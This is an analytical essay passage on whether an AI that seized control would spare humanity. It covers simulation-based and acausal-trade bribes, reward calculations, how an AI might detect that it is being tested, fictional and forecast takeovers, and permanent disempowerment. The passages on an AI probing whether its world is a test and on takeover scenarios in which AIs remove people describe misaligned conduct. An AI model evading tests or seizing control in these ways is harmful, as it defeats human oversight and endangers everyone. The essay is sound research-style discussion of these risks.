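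## Sparing people for a reward from elsewhere

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that about half of humanity would survive a takeover rests largely on the possibility that someone would reward AIs for keeping people alive. After a takeover nobody on Earth would have much to offer, so the reward would have to come from elsewhere. Perhaps the AI's world is a simulation, and whoever runs it rewards AIs for sparing people. Or perhaps other civilisations kept control of their own AIs and would use some of their resources to reward AIs that spare their makers. Either way, an AI that didn't care about people at all might spare them because doing so would take few resources and might earn a reward.

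Rolf Nelson suggested a version of this in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined a rogue AI about to turn the Earth into a computer to calculate something to 400 decimal places. If people planned to simulate such AIs in a future where they had built a friendly one, the rogue AI couldn't be sure it wasn't in a simulation. Nelson called this a possible "last line of defense". In a blog post that December, *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he explained that he said "possible" and "last" because the plan could fail in many ways.

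Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "anthropic capture". Anthropic reasoning means working out which observer you are likely to be. An AI is captured if it suspects it is simulated and tries to please whoever is running the simulation.

### Ten planets for one

The most detailed proposal comes from David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. It works like this:

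1. A civilisation builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and spreads across a large part of the universe.
2. It simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over the world.
3. When a simulated AI takes over, the civilisation watches what it does. To pass, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes much smarter or starts testing whether its world is real.
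4. If the AI passes, the civilisation reveals itself and gives it ten planets in the outside world. If it fails, the civilisation stops it, and the most it can hope for is a computer to run on.
5. An AI that takes over the real world can't tell that it isn't in one of these tests, so it changes its code too. It can then take the rest of the universe, but it has already bound itself to leave people alone.

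Suppose a paperclip-making AI thinks it is 90% likely to be in a test that would reward it with ten planets for sparing people. If it is in the real world instead, sparing them loses it one planet. On average, sparing them gains it nine planets and loses it a tenth of a planet. It should spare them as long as it puts the chance of a test above one in eleven.

The AI would give up more by sparing people if doing so delayed it, since a year's delay could put about three galaxies out of its reach. Matolcsi would raise the reward to match. He calculates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach, even if alien civilisations were claiming space in the meantime.

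Matolcsi's offer is more attractive to an AI that mainly wants to stay switched on. One extra planet would barely improve its chances of survival in the real world, but failing a test could end its existence. He thinks such an AI might hand power to a successor that served humanity, in return for protection.

### Trade without communication

The AI and whoever offers the reward could also make this deal without exchanging messages. Decision theorists call this acausal trade because neither side's actions affect the other.

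Suppose Anna and Ben live on islands that no ship or signal can travel between. Turtles nest on Anna's island, and Ben loves turtles. Ben's island has an old lighthouse that Anna would hate to see fall down. Anna could guard the nests or Ben could repair the lighthouse in a day, and each would happily give up a day to get what the other could provide. Each also knows the other well enough to predict accurately what they will decide. If each is willing to do the work only if they predict that the other will too, both can do it and be better off, although neither will ever see what the other has done.

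This works only if Ben's decision depends on Anna's. If he would repair the lighthouse anyway, Anna has no reason to get out of bed. Nate Soares makes the same point using a rock with "cooperate" written on it. An AI gains nothing by cooperating with the rock, because the rock will do the same thing whatever the AI does.

Under causal decision theory, Anna should stay in bed in any case, because the theory counts only what an action causes, and guarding turtles doesn't get lighthouses repaired. Under rival theories, which Soares groups as logical decision theory, Anna should take into account that Ben's prediction depends on how she reasons.

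In the trade version of Matolcsi's proposal, an AI has taken over its world, and a civilisation somewhere the AI can't reach has solved alignment. The civilisation rewards the AI by making some paperclips if it predicts that the AI will spare its makers. Matolcsi considers this basically the same as the simulation version, since simulating an AI is a good way to predict what it will do. But he thinks actual simulations might also persuade an AI that follows causal decision theory, because sparing people inside a simulation would cause the reward.

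### Somebody has to pay

Soares wrote *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) because he kept meeting people who thought logical decision theory would make AIs generous. He argues that a paperclip-making AI would cooperate only if it expected to end up with more paperclips, and that it would owe nothing to people who built it by accident.

He also doubts that people could make the deal themselves by keeping an AI locked up until it promised them a share of the universe. They would have to understand its mind well enough to tell whether it would keep the promise, and anyone who could do that could probably build a friendly AI instead.

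Matolcsi agrees that somebody has to pay. Despite the title of his essay, he says there is no clever trick in it, only luckier worlds buying the survival of unluckier ones. The size of the payment can be compared with the AI's loss. Let p be the AI's credence that a payer exists, r the share of a universe that the payer would give it, and c the share that it would lose by sparing people. An AI that values every extra bit of the universe equally should spare them if

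$$p \times r > c$$

In the terms of the earlier test, p × r is the AI's whole reason V for wanting people alive, and c is its net gain from removing them, A + R − K. (If the AI is in a simulation it doesn't really lose c, but this hardly matters when p is small.)

The table starts with a one in 1,000 chance that someone would reward the AI with a millionth of a universe, and with a year's delay, which loses the AI about one part in five billion. The chance and the size of the reward are invented. The figures for p × r and c are in billionths of a universe.

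| Case | p | r | p × r | c | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 1,000 | 1 millionth | 1 | 0.2 | Spares people |
| Payer ten times less likely | 1 in 10,000 | 1 millionth | 0.1 | 0.2 | Removes people |
| Payment ten times smaller | 1 in 1,000 | 1 ten-millionth | 0.1 | 0.2 | Removes people |
| Ten years' delay | 1 in 1,000 | 1 millionth | 1 | 2 | Removes people |
| Payer 100 times less likely, payment 100 times larger | 1 in 100,000 | 1 ten-thousandth | 1 | 0.2 | Spares people |
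| Payer 100 times less likely, four days' delay | 1 in 100,000 | 1 millionth | 0.01 | 0.002 | Spares people |

Changing any one of the starting values by a factor of ten in the wrong direction reverses the decision, and nobody knows p or r to within a factor of ten.

Whoever offers the reward must offer at least c/p of everything they own. For a year's delay, that share is one part in five million if p is one in 1,000, but a fifth if p is one in a billion. If p is less than c, even offering everything would not be enough.

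Greenblatt, commenting on Matolcsi's essay, is optimistic about these numbers. He guesses that civilisations of evolved creatures control about half of all resources, and thinks that even if they controlled only a thousandth, they could probably prevent the worst of the killing using only a small part of what they had. Matolcsi notes that if everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, the shares of 80 people would add up to his one part in 100 million. If p were one in 1,000, it would take the shares of 80,000 people, which still seems few out of eight billion.

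### Whether a superintelligence would be fooled

The simulation version fails if the AI can tell that its world is real, and Soares is confident that a superintelligence could. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run. It also contains a convincing explanation of where the AI came from. The AI could test whether its world is real by making brilliant trades and checking whether stock markets reacted as they would if real people were trading, or by setting problems that only an enormous computer could solve.

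These are good objections to a test run by people with present technology. Matolcsi replies that a civilisation with the resources of whole galaxies could do much better, and could interfere with the AI's senses or even its thoughts. If all else failed, it could let life evolve on real planets under a fake sky. The AI also has to decide early, because it forfeits the reward if it investigates first. The proposal depends on the AI being only moderately superhuman when it takes over, because a much smarter AI might know whether it was being tested without investigating.

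Adding more simulations may not help either. Soares argues that the number of copies makes no difference to an AI that cares about the universe beyond its own senses. If it cares about the total number of paperclips, a million tests that each give it ten planets add no more paperclips than one test that gives it ten million planets. Matolcsi agrees that this is true of an ideal reasoner, but thinks the first AI to take over might not be one. But he concedes that an AI might be politically shrewd and still refuse to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it has never seen.

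### Whether any civilisation succeeds

If every civilisation loses control of its AI, nobody is left to reward an AI for sparing people. Soares thinks civilisations that keep control might be too rare to help us, even if alignment has a fair chance of working. Some physicists think that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Even if they are right, a 20% chance that humanity succeeds doesn't mean it succeeds in 20% of the branches. Similarly, an engineer who gives a new bridge a 20% chance of standing doesn't expect one in five copies of it to stand. She expects nearly all of them to stand or nearly all to fall, depending on whether the design is sound.

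If humanity needed 75 lucky coin tosses in a row to survive, the branches where it survived would make up about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total. The reachable universe has roughly that many stars, so even if the survivors traded away everything they had, they could barely get one star for the branches where humanity lost.

Matolcsi answers that the reward could also come from people who aren't near-copies of us, such as those in branches that split from ours 200 years ago, where different people were born and history went better. Soares agrees that survival becomes much more likely if the split was even 50 years ago, but says that more distant relatives would also have far more doomed civilisations to rescue, and less reason to choose ours. Some commenters suggested a kind of insurance pool, in which many alien species that succeeded would rescue those that didn't. Soares expects the required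 contributions to be large, because whatever makes alignment hard for one species probably makes it hard for the others.

Soares had argued that rescuers would waste most of their payments on imaginary civilisations, because they couldn't work out which ones had really existed. When the two of them then tried to agree on terms for a bet, he conceded that rescuers could instead look for a real species in their own region that was about to launch a dangerous AI. But in that case, he said, they might as well show themselves and buy the species from its AI openly. He still thinks that people's fate would depend mostly on what the aliens happened to want.

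### Whether the survivors would pay for people

Even a rich and friendly civilisation might not keep a promise that its frightened ancestors made. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay compares the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replies that an adult probably would honour a solemn vow to spend one part in 100 million of the fortune on them. Even a 50% chance that the survivors break the promise only halves p, which matters little if the offer is generous.

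The survivors might also find better uses for the resources. Soares suspects that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two small ones, which would make this a bad trade for anyone who wants as much happiness as possible. Matolcsi grants that such a person should refuse it, but he would still give up the resources because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He needs only a small minority to feel the same way.

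Other parties could make competing offers. Soares asks why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to people, instead of for building giant gold obelisks or being very good at achieving its own goals. If someone who exists with credence q would pay a share s for an Earth without people, the AI spares them only if

$$p \times r > c + q \times s$$

In the table's starting case, an equally likely offer of the same reward for an Earth covered in obelisks would cancel out the offer from humanity's friends, and the AI would remove people to avoid the delay. Matolcsi thinks the friends would probably offer more than those who want obelisks. An AI that wondered who would simulate Earth just before a takeover would think of humanity's descendants early on, and he thinks friendly descendants would have at least as much reason to do it as anyone else. This is plausible, but an AI that had won a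 real takeover could also simulate its own past. Another commenter points out that such an AI could reward its simulated younger selves for ignoring people. Matolcsi replies that it would have to offer more than humans who would give up many planets to save one, which would be a bad trade for an AI that valued all planets equally.

Several people have tried to raise p by writing to future AIs. *Message to Any Future AI* argues that an AI reading it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence. Chakrabarti (2025) revised an open letter begging future AIs to spare humanity because they might be in a test, or aliens might be watching how they treat weaker creatures. The letter adds that an AI that spares its makers might encourage its own creations to spare it. Matolcsi says he published his essay mainly to give a future AI evidence that some people would really reward it for sparing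 humanity. But people in danger have every reason to promise a reward, so their promises are better evidence that they want to live than that any survivors will provide it.

### Aliens who buy records

Whoever offers the reward might want something that takes fewer resources to keep than living people. Soares suggests in a 2022 essay that an AI might scan human brains before destroying them, in case it later meets aliens who would trade for the scans. If the aliens were kind, they might give the people in the scans somewhere to live.

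The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the most plausible story Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky know in which humanity goes on living after a superintelligence arrives. The AI's probes spread out to harvest stars and eventually meet distant aliens with a superintelligence of their own. The aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth and run digital humans for their own purposes. It would be debatable whether everyone had technically died, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this a happy ending.

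The bet is much better for records than for living people. If a record needs only a few kilograms of material and causes no delay, c is almost zero, and even a remote chance of a modest payment makes it worth keeping. The AI would have no reason to keep the people as well unless the buyer would pay enough extra for them. Matolcsi tries to deal with this by proposing to pay ten planets for leaving people free on Earth, but only two if the AI killed their bodies and ran their minds as software. An AI that lost three galaxies by waiting a year would still take the two planets, so he would have to increase the difference enormously.

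Aliens who wanted specimens or entertainment might be satisfied with a record of humanity. Matolcsi thinks the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, so an AI that hoped to sell to aliens might have to wait tens of millions of years. A record would be much easier to look after for that long than a planet full of people.

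## How fiction and scenarios keep people alive

In many novels and films, a superintelligence lets people live. This is poor evidence about real ones, since a story without people would have few readers or viewers. In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, Fetlińska (2018) mentions this as one possible reason why Banks put humans in his novels, even though his AIs have livelier personalities. Still, a novelist has to decide things that a short argument can skip, such as what the machines want with people and what the people do all day.

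### The Culture

The Culture is a civilisation spread across the galaxy in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, the first published in 1987. Vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run its ships and its Orbitals, giant rings in space where most people live. People have no money, laws or compulsory work. They usually live for three or four centuries and can switch off pain. The Minds don't need them for anything. In his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks wrote that the humans on a ship have "a status somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

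Banks offers several reasons why the Minds put up with humans. In the essay, he argues that interest comes from the unknown, so any self-respecting AI would hate a universe that was uniform and fully understood. It would think filling the galaxy with copies of one machine was mad and, worse, boring. In a later interview, *In conversation with David Conyers* (Conyers, 2011), Banks said that humans in a way give the Minds a reason to live and something to do.

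Boredom, like the curiosity Elon Musk hopes for, would give an AI a reason to want variety, but not to want people in particular. The Minds also seem to have plenty to do. Fetlińska describes how, in the novel *Excession*, they spend their spare time inventing universes with different physical laws and playing in them.

A better explanation is that somebody made the Minds this way. Banks says that the Culture's AIs are designed, within very broad limits, to want to live, experience things and understand them. Fetlińska reports that in *Look to Windward*, AIs reflect the character of the civilisation that built them, and that a civilisation would be foolish to build something cleverer than itself that loathed it. She argues that the Minds have emotions like ours, and look after people out of the empathy and respect these produce. If so, the Culture is a story about people who succeeded in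 making AIs care about them, and it doesn't support the hope that an AI would spare us without caring about us.

Banks never explained how the Culture came to combine such power with such decency, or why the decency lasted. He told Roberts (2014) that he had never worked out the Culture's early history, and told Conyers that he had so far resisted the urge to explain the combination. The Culture is about nine thousand years old, and AIs have designed its AIs for nearly all that time. If each generation of Minds had a 1% chance of permanently losing its concern for people, the chance that any concern was left after a hundred generations would be only 37%. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* suggests that the Minds present at the founding must have locked in their own values. That would explain why the Culture keeps humans in physical space when it could simulate sentient beings, and why it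 refuses to Sublime, or leave the material universe, as other civilisations at its level of technology do.

Whether planets stay whole also depends on the Minds' tastes. Banks calculates that the matter in one Earth-sized planet could make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times Earth's surface area, so taking the planet apart would provide 30,000 times as much living space. The Culture considers dismantling planets delinquent and builds with comets, asteroids and dust instead.

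Critics disagree about how free the Culture's people are. Any citizen can call a vote on anything, and people decide for themselves whether to have children, though by custom each has one. They can leave, but they then lose the Culture's technology, and its diplomatic service, Contact, supervises their arrival elsewhere. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), the critic Alan Jacobs points out that the Minds invented the language people speak in order to shape how they think. He suspects that the Minds' power is largely control over those who speak their language and use their drugs. Banks told Roberts "La Culture: c'est moi" and said that people there are absolutely in command of their technology. But he writes in the essay that machines carry out the results of the votes, and that the most arrogant ships only pretend to listen to their passengers.

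### Batteries

In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines keep people as a source of power. Humans blackened the sky to cut off the machines' sunlight, so the machines grow people in pods and collect their body heat. These people spend their lives in a simulation of the late twentieth century without knowing it.

Morpheus, who leads a group of rebels, says that a human body produces more than 25,000 BTUs of heat, or about 26 million joules. He doesn't say over what period. At 100 watts, it would take three days. All this energy comes from food, and the machines could recover very little of it, because physics limits how much work any engine can get from heat. If the body is at 37 °C and the air outside is at freezing point, the limit is

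$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}} = 1 - \frac{273}{310} \approx 12\%$$

with both temperatures in kelvin. So for every 100 watts of food, the machines would get back at most 12 watts of electricity, before subtracting what they use to run the pods and the simulation. If they burned the food in an ordinary power station, they would get about 40.

The machines would also have to find food for the people they keep. No crops grow under a black sky, and Morpheus says the machines feed the dead to the living. An adult body contains roughly 125,000 kilocalories, enough to feed another person for about two months. Over a 70-year life, a person eats about 400 times as much as one body provides.

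Morpheus adds in the same sentence that the machines combine the body heat with "a form of fusion". Fusion would solve the machines' energy problem and leave them with no use for people, which undermines the film's stated reason for keeping them alive. The sequel, *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), makes it clearer that the machines could do without people. When Neo, the hero, says that the machines need human beings to survive, the program that designed the simulation answers, "There are levels of survival we are prepared to accept."

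### Borrowed brains

Dan Simmons's novels *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990) have a more plausible version of the same idea. People travel between planets through portals supplied by the TechnoCore, a civilisation of AIs that stopped taking human orders long ago. The AIs use the brain of everyone who steps through a portal as computing hardware to help them build a godlike mind. The travellers live prosperous lives and don't know that their brains are being used.

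Human brains are much better as computers than as batteries. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match a human brain. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, performs about that many on 700 watts. A brain uses 20 watts and the whole body uses 100, so a person is still about seven times as efficient as the chip.

The comparison changes if the energy has to come from sunlight. Crops that store 0.5% of the sunlight they receive need 20,000 watts of it to feed one person. Solar panels that convert 20% need 3,500 watts to run the chip. An AI would therefore do better to use a field to power today's chips than to feed people, even if it could make a brain run its programs, which nobody knows how to do. Simmons doesn't explain why AIs that can build doors between the stars can't build anything better than a brain, or at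 least grow brains without growing whole people.

He does show what happens when usefulness is the only reason for keeping people. The AIs split into factions. One wants to keep living alongside humanity, another thinks people have outlived their usefulness and wants to get rid of them, and a third cares only about the godlike mind. People save themselves by destroying the portals, which works only because the AIs still depend on something people can reach.

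### Machines that lose interest

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) is written as lectures by a computer that the US military built to plan wars. Golem finds war uninteresting and refuses to do the job, so the military hands it over to scientists at MIT. It lectures them on evolution, human nature and itself. It says that intelligence rises through levels separated by zones of silence, and that a mind that crosses one of these zones can no longer talk to those below. Golem then stops talking, and in an afterword one of the scientists considers what might have happened to it but reaches no conclusion.

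In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, the AI on his computer. She loves him too, along with 641 other people. Eventually she and all the other AIs of her kind leave for somewhere outside the physical world, even though she still loves Theodore.

Banks also has machines like these. In *Look to Windward*, according to Fetlińska, several civilisations tried to build "perfect" AIs with none of their makers' character, and the AIs Sublimed almost immediately. They do no harm, though they are the nearest thing in the Culture novels to a superintelligence that nobody has taught to care about people.

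All three authors make the machines harmless by letting them grow without using anything people need. Golem's growth is purely intellectual, the perfect AIs leave the universe, and Samantha tells Theodore that the AIs have written an upgrade that lets them think without matter. As far as anyone knows, computing requires matter and energy. An AI that left Earth for a better place to compute would presumably settle around a star, and might later come back for the Sun. Before leaving, it would also have a reason to stop people from building a rival.

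Even if most superintelligences preferred to leave, one that stayed could still take the Earth. And a company that lost its best product overnight, like the one that sold Theodore his AI, would probably build another.

### The inner planets

In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), automated companies and other artificial minds, which the human characters call the Vile Offspring, take the inner planets apart to build shells of computers around the Sun. People can't join the machines' economy without altering their own minds so much that they would hardly be people any more. The human survivors flee to cities floating in Saturn's atmosphere, and later leave the solar system.

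The refugees in the novel survive because they moved away from the Sun before the Offspring moved outwards, not because anyone decided to spare them, and they have to keep moving. The Offspring also recreate long-dead people from whatever records exist and send them to Saturn, where the refugees have to house them. Stross has written on his blog that the book only looks optimistic, and that most of humanity dies in the background before returning in mutilated form.

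The escape is the weak point in the story. The refugees' need for air, food and protection from radiation slows them down, while the minds chasing them have the energy output of a star. Stross gives the refugees alien technology and a very intelligent AI that looks like a cat and helps them for its own purposes.

### Three forecasts

Some non-fiction writers have made similar predictions. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, thought extinction might not be the most frightening result, and he asked readers to think of the different ways that people treat animals. He suggested that a superhuman mind might want many minds of roughly human ability as components, some to process signals and others to do a single job with a dedication that would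 put a person in a mental hospital today. These minds would not be biological, but they might be the closest thing left to human beings.

For people who chose to remain as they were, the best Vinge could hope for was "benign treatment", perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. He liked a rule he attributed to the mathematician I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. But he admitted that it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it, and that most of his friends didn't believe in it.

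The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017). In one, the zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some people alive for much the same reasons we keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. He points out that we design zoos to please visitors more than pandas, so the people in this scenario would be less happy than they could be.

Tegmark's AI might need only a small breeding population. By an old rule of thumb in conservation biology, a species needs about 500 breeding adults to keep its genetic variety in the long run. If the AI kept 500 people, it would save one person in every 16 million. Tegmark doesn't explain why it would go on wanting a zoo. Zoos run by people stay open because each generation of children wants to see the animals, but a single AI might want to see people only once.

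In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that aims to be an accurate prediction, the AI spends about three months building factories and solar panels around people. In mid-2030 it kills everyone to make room for more solar panels, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies, in case the AI wants to study or revive them. The Irish Examiner article also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the scenario, has since pushed back his timeline.

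A few years later, the Earth also has engineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in imitation offices all day, reading reports of what the AI is doing and enthusiastically approving. This satisfies some drives the AI kept from its training, when it needed approval from real people. The AI values something like humanity and spends resources on it, but it would have been harder to get approval from the people who already existed.

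The creatures are the least expected part of the scenario and, I think, the most useful. They show how an AI could have a lasting wish for human company or approval and satisfy it without saving anyone. The scenario doesn't explain why the AI's drives should take this form, when a recording of applause might have been enough to satisfy them.

### Six ways of being kept

People in these works survive in very different ways, and "spared" covers nearly all of them:

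| How people live on | Example | Who decides how many there are | Whether they can leave | If the keeper's reason lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | *Her* | People | Yes | There is no keeper, but nobody protects them from the next AI |
| In a reserve | The Culture | People, within the space they have | Yes, without the technology | The keeper can take the space back |
| As a sample | Tegmark's zoo | The keeper | No | The zoo closes |
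| Altered | The creatures in *AI 2027* | The keeper | They wouldn't want to | The keeper alters or replaces them |
| As stored data | The scans in *AI 2027* | The keeper decides how many to run | No | The keeper deletes the files |
| Farmed | *The Matrix* | The keeper | Only by escaping | The farm closes |

People can't always tell whether they are being left alone, which sounds the safest, or are part of someone's experiment. Banks told Conyers that the Culture discovered Earth in 1977 and has left it alone as part of a control group, to test whether interfering with other planets does any good. So people on Earth run their own affairs only because the Culture needs some untouched planets for comparison. Jacobs recounts in The New Atlantis that, in the story about this visit, one member of the expedition wants the Culture to step in and clean up the planet and another recommends destroying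 it.

A reserve gives people more if the keeper is generous, but the keeper still decides where its boundary lies. The Culture is an unusually good reserve because its people can have children, vote and leave. For someone deciding whether to live in a reserve, these freedoms are probably more important than material comfort.

In the other four cases, people don't even control how many of them there are. The machines in *The Matrix* grow as many people as they want. They have also destroyed the free city of Zion five times, each time letting a few chosen people rebuild it. Keeping only a sample of people is easy to reverse, since 500 people with enough room could become millions in a few centuries. Stored people could come back too, but only if whoever holds their files wants to run them.

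Alteration may be the hardest to undo, because the altered people might not want to be changed back. The creatures in the imitation offices would say they were delighted with their lives. Their happiness might be real, but we couldn't use it to judge whether the AI had treated humanity well, because the AI designed them to approve.

One category can also turn into another. A keeper that wanted only information could save resources by replacing a reserve with a sample, and later replacing the sample with a file.

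### Living well without control

A superintelligence that cares about people might keep them in a large reserve where they live well for as long as the stars last but never again decide what happens outside it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, presents this as a likely result of building advanced AI soon.

The essay's case for expecting good lives starts with factory farming, where animals suffer because people get something from them and the suffering is a side effect of getting it more cheaply. A superintelligence that had no use for people would have no such reason to make them suffer. If it cared about them enough to set aside some resources, it could easily provide things like good medicine and wise government, so people would be short only of matter and energy.

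This is a reasonable answer to the factory-farm comparison as long as the AI has no use for people. It doesn't apply to an AI that keeps people so that it can study them or have them approve of its work, because that AI might get more from them by treating them badly. The essay also acknowledges that everything depends on the AI having some concern for humanity, and suggests that training on human writing might supply it.

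*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* still describes the outcome as an enormous loss. A mind can do only so much thinking with a given amount of matter, so people with a small allowance of matter could never become the equals of the AIs in charge. After the stars have burned out, a small allowance would also run out sooner.

How bad this seems depends partly on whether you look at what people would have or at what they would have lost. If the AI gave people a billionth of the galaxies that Toby Ord counts as reachable, they would get 20 galaxies, or roughly 250 stars for everyone alive today, which most people would call wealth. But someone who thinks the future's value is proportional to the number of good lives in it would say that humanity had lost 99.9999999% of what it could have had, and that this future was only slightly better than extinction. Ord defines an existential catastrophe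 as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and a permanent reserve could meet that definition even if everyone in it was always happy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises another objection in *Amputation of Destiny*. He asks readers whether they would prefer a Culture with the same health, wealth and freedom but no Minds. He expects that many would, because the Minds have replaced humans as the main characters in the story of intelligent life. He says the humans need to feel needed, and the Minds don't need them. Banks saw this problem too, and let people feel useful by helping less fortunate civilisations through Contact. Yudkowsky answers that any Mind could do the same work better and almost instantly, so the jobs exist only to keep people happy. His complaint applies even to a superintelligence that is entirely on our side. He would rather let people grow slowly into Minds themselves,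 with no greater beings nearby in the meantime.

A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* replies that people do need the Minds, because humans who wanted power have destroyed one civilisation after another and would do it again. This is a serious point in favour of the Culture, since hardly anybody has much control over humanity's future now, and the few who do have not always used it well. Someone who has spent their life under a bad government might give up a one in eight billion share of that control for four centuries of good health. Many people also find meaning in friends, children and games without being needed to shape the galaxy's future.

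The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. By that standard, people kept in a comfortable reserve would be permanently unfree. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* instead describes a superintelligence that sets the conditions people live under, as physics does now, without making their choices for them. Unlike the laws of physics, though, a superintelligence could decide to treat people differently.

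The disagreement affects how fast people should build AI. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity could wait as long as 1,000 years before creating a superintelligence and still claim far more of the universe than an AI would leave it. By Ord's figures, waiting that long would put about one galaxy in five million out of reach. But about 60 million people die every year, and some of them might have lived much longer with a superintelligence's help, even in a reserve. The essay suggests that people who care about this could have their brains frozen in the hope of later revival. Since hardly anyone does, it suggests that few would take the argument seriously. That seems unfair, because someone can reasonably expect an AI to cure ageing and still doubt that anything could revive a frozen brain.

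One commenter on the essay thinks permanent disempowerment would be hard to keep stable, because people would die out if the AIs valued them slightly less relative to other uses of the same resources, and would get a real share of power if the AIs valued them slightly more. The range in between may be wider than that, since an AI could care a great deal about people's comfort and very little about their opinions. But if its concern did fade, people couldn't restore it by voting, fighting or striking.
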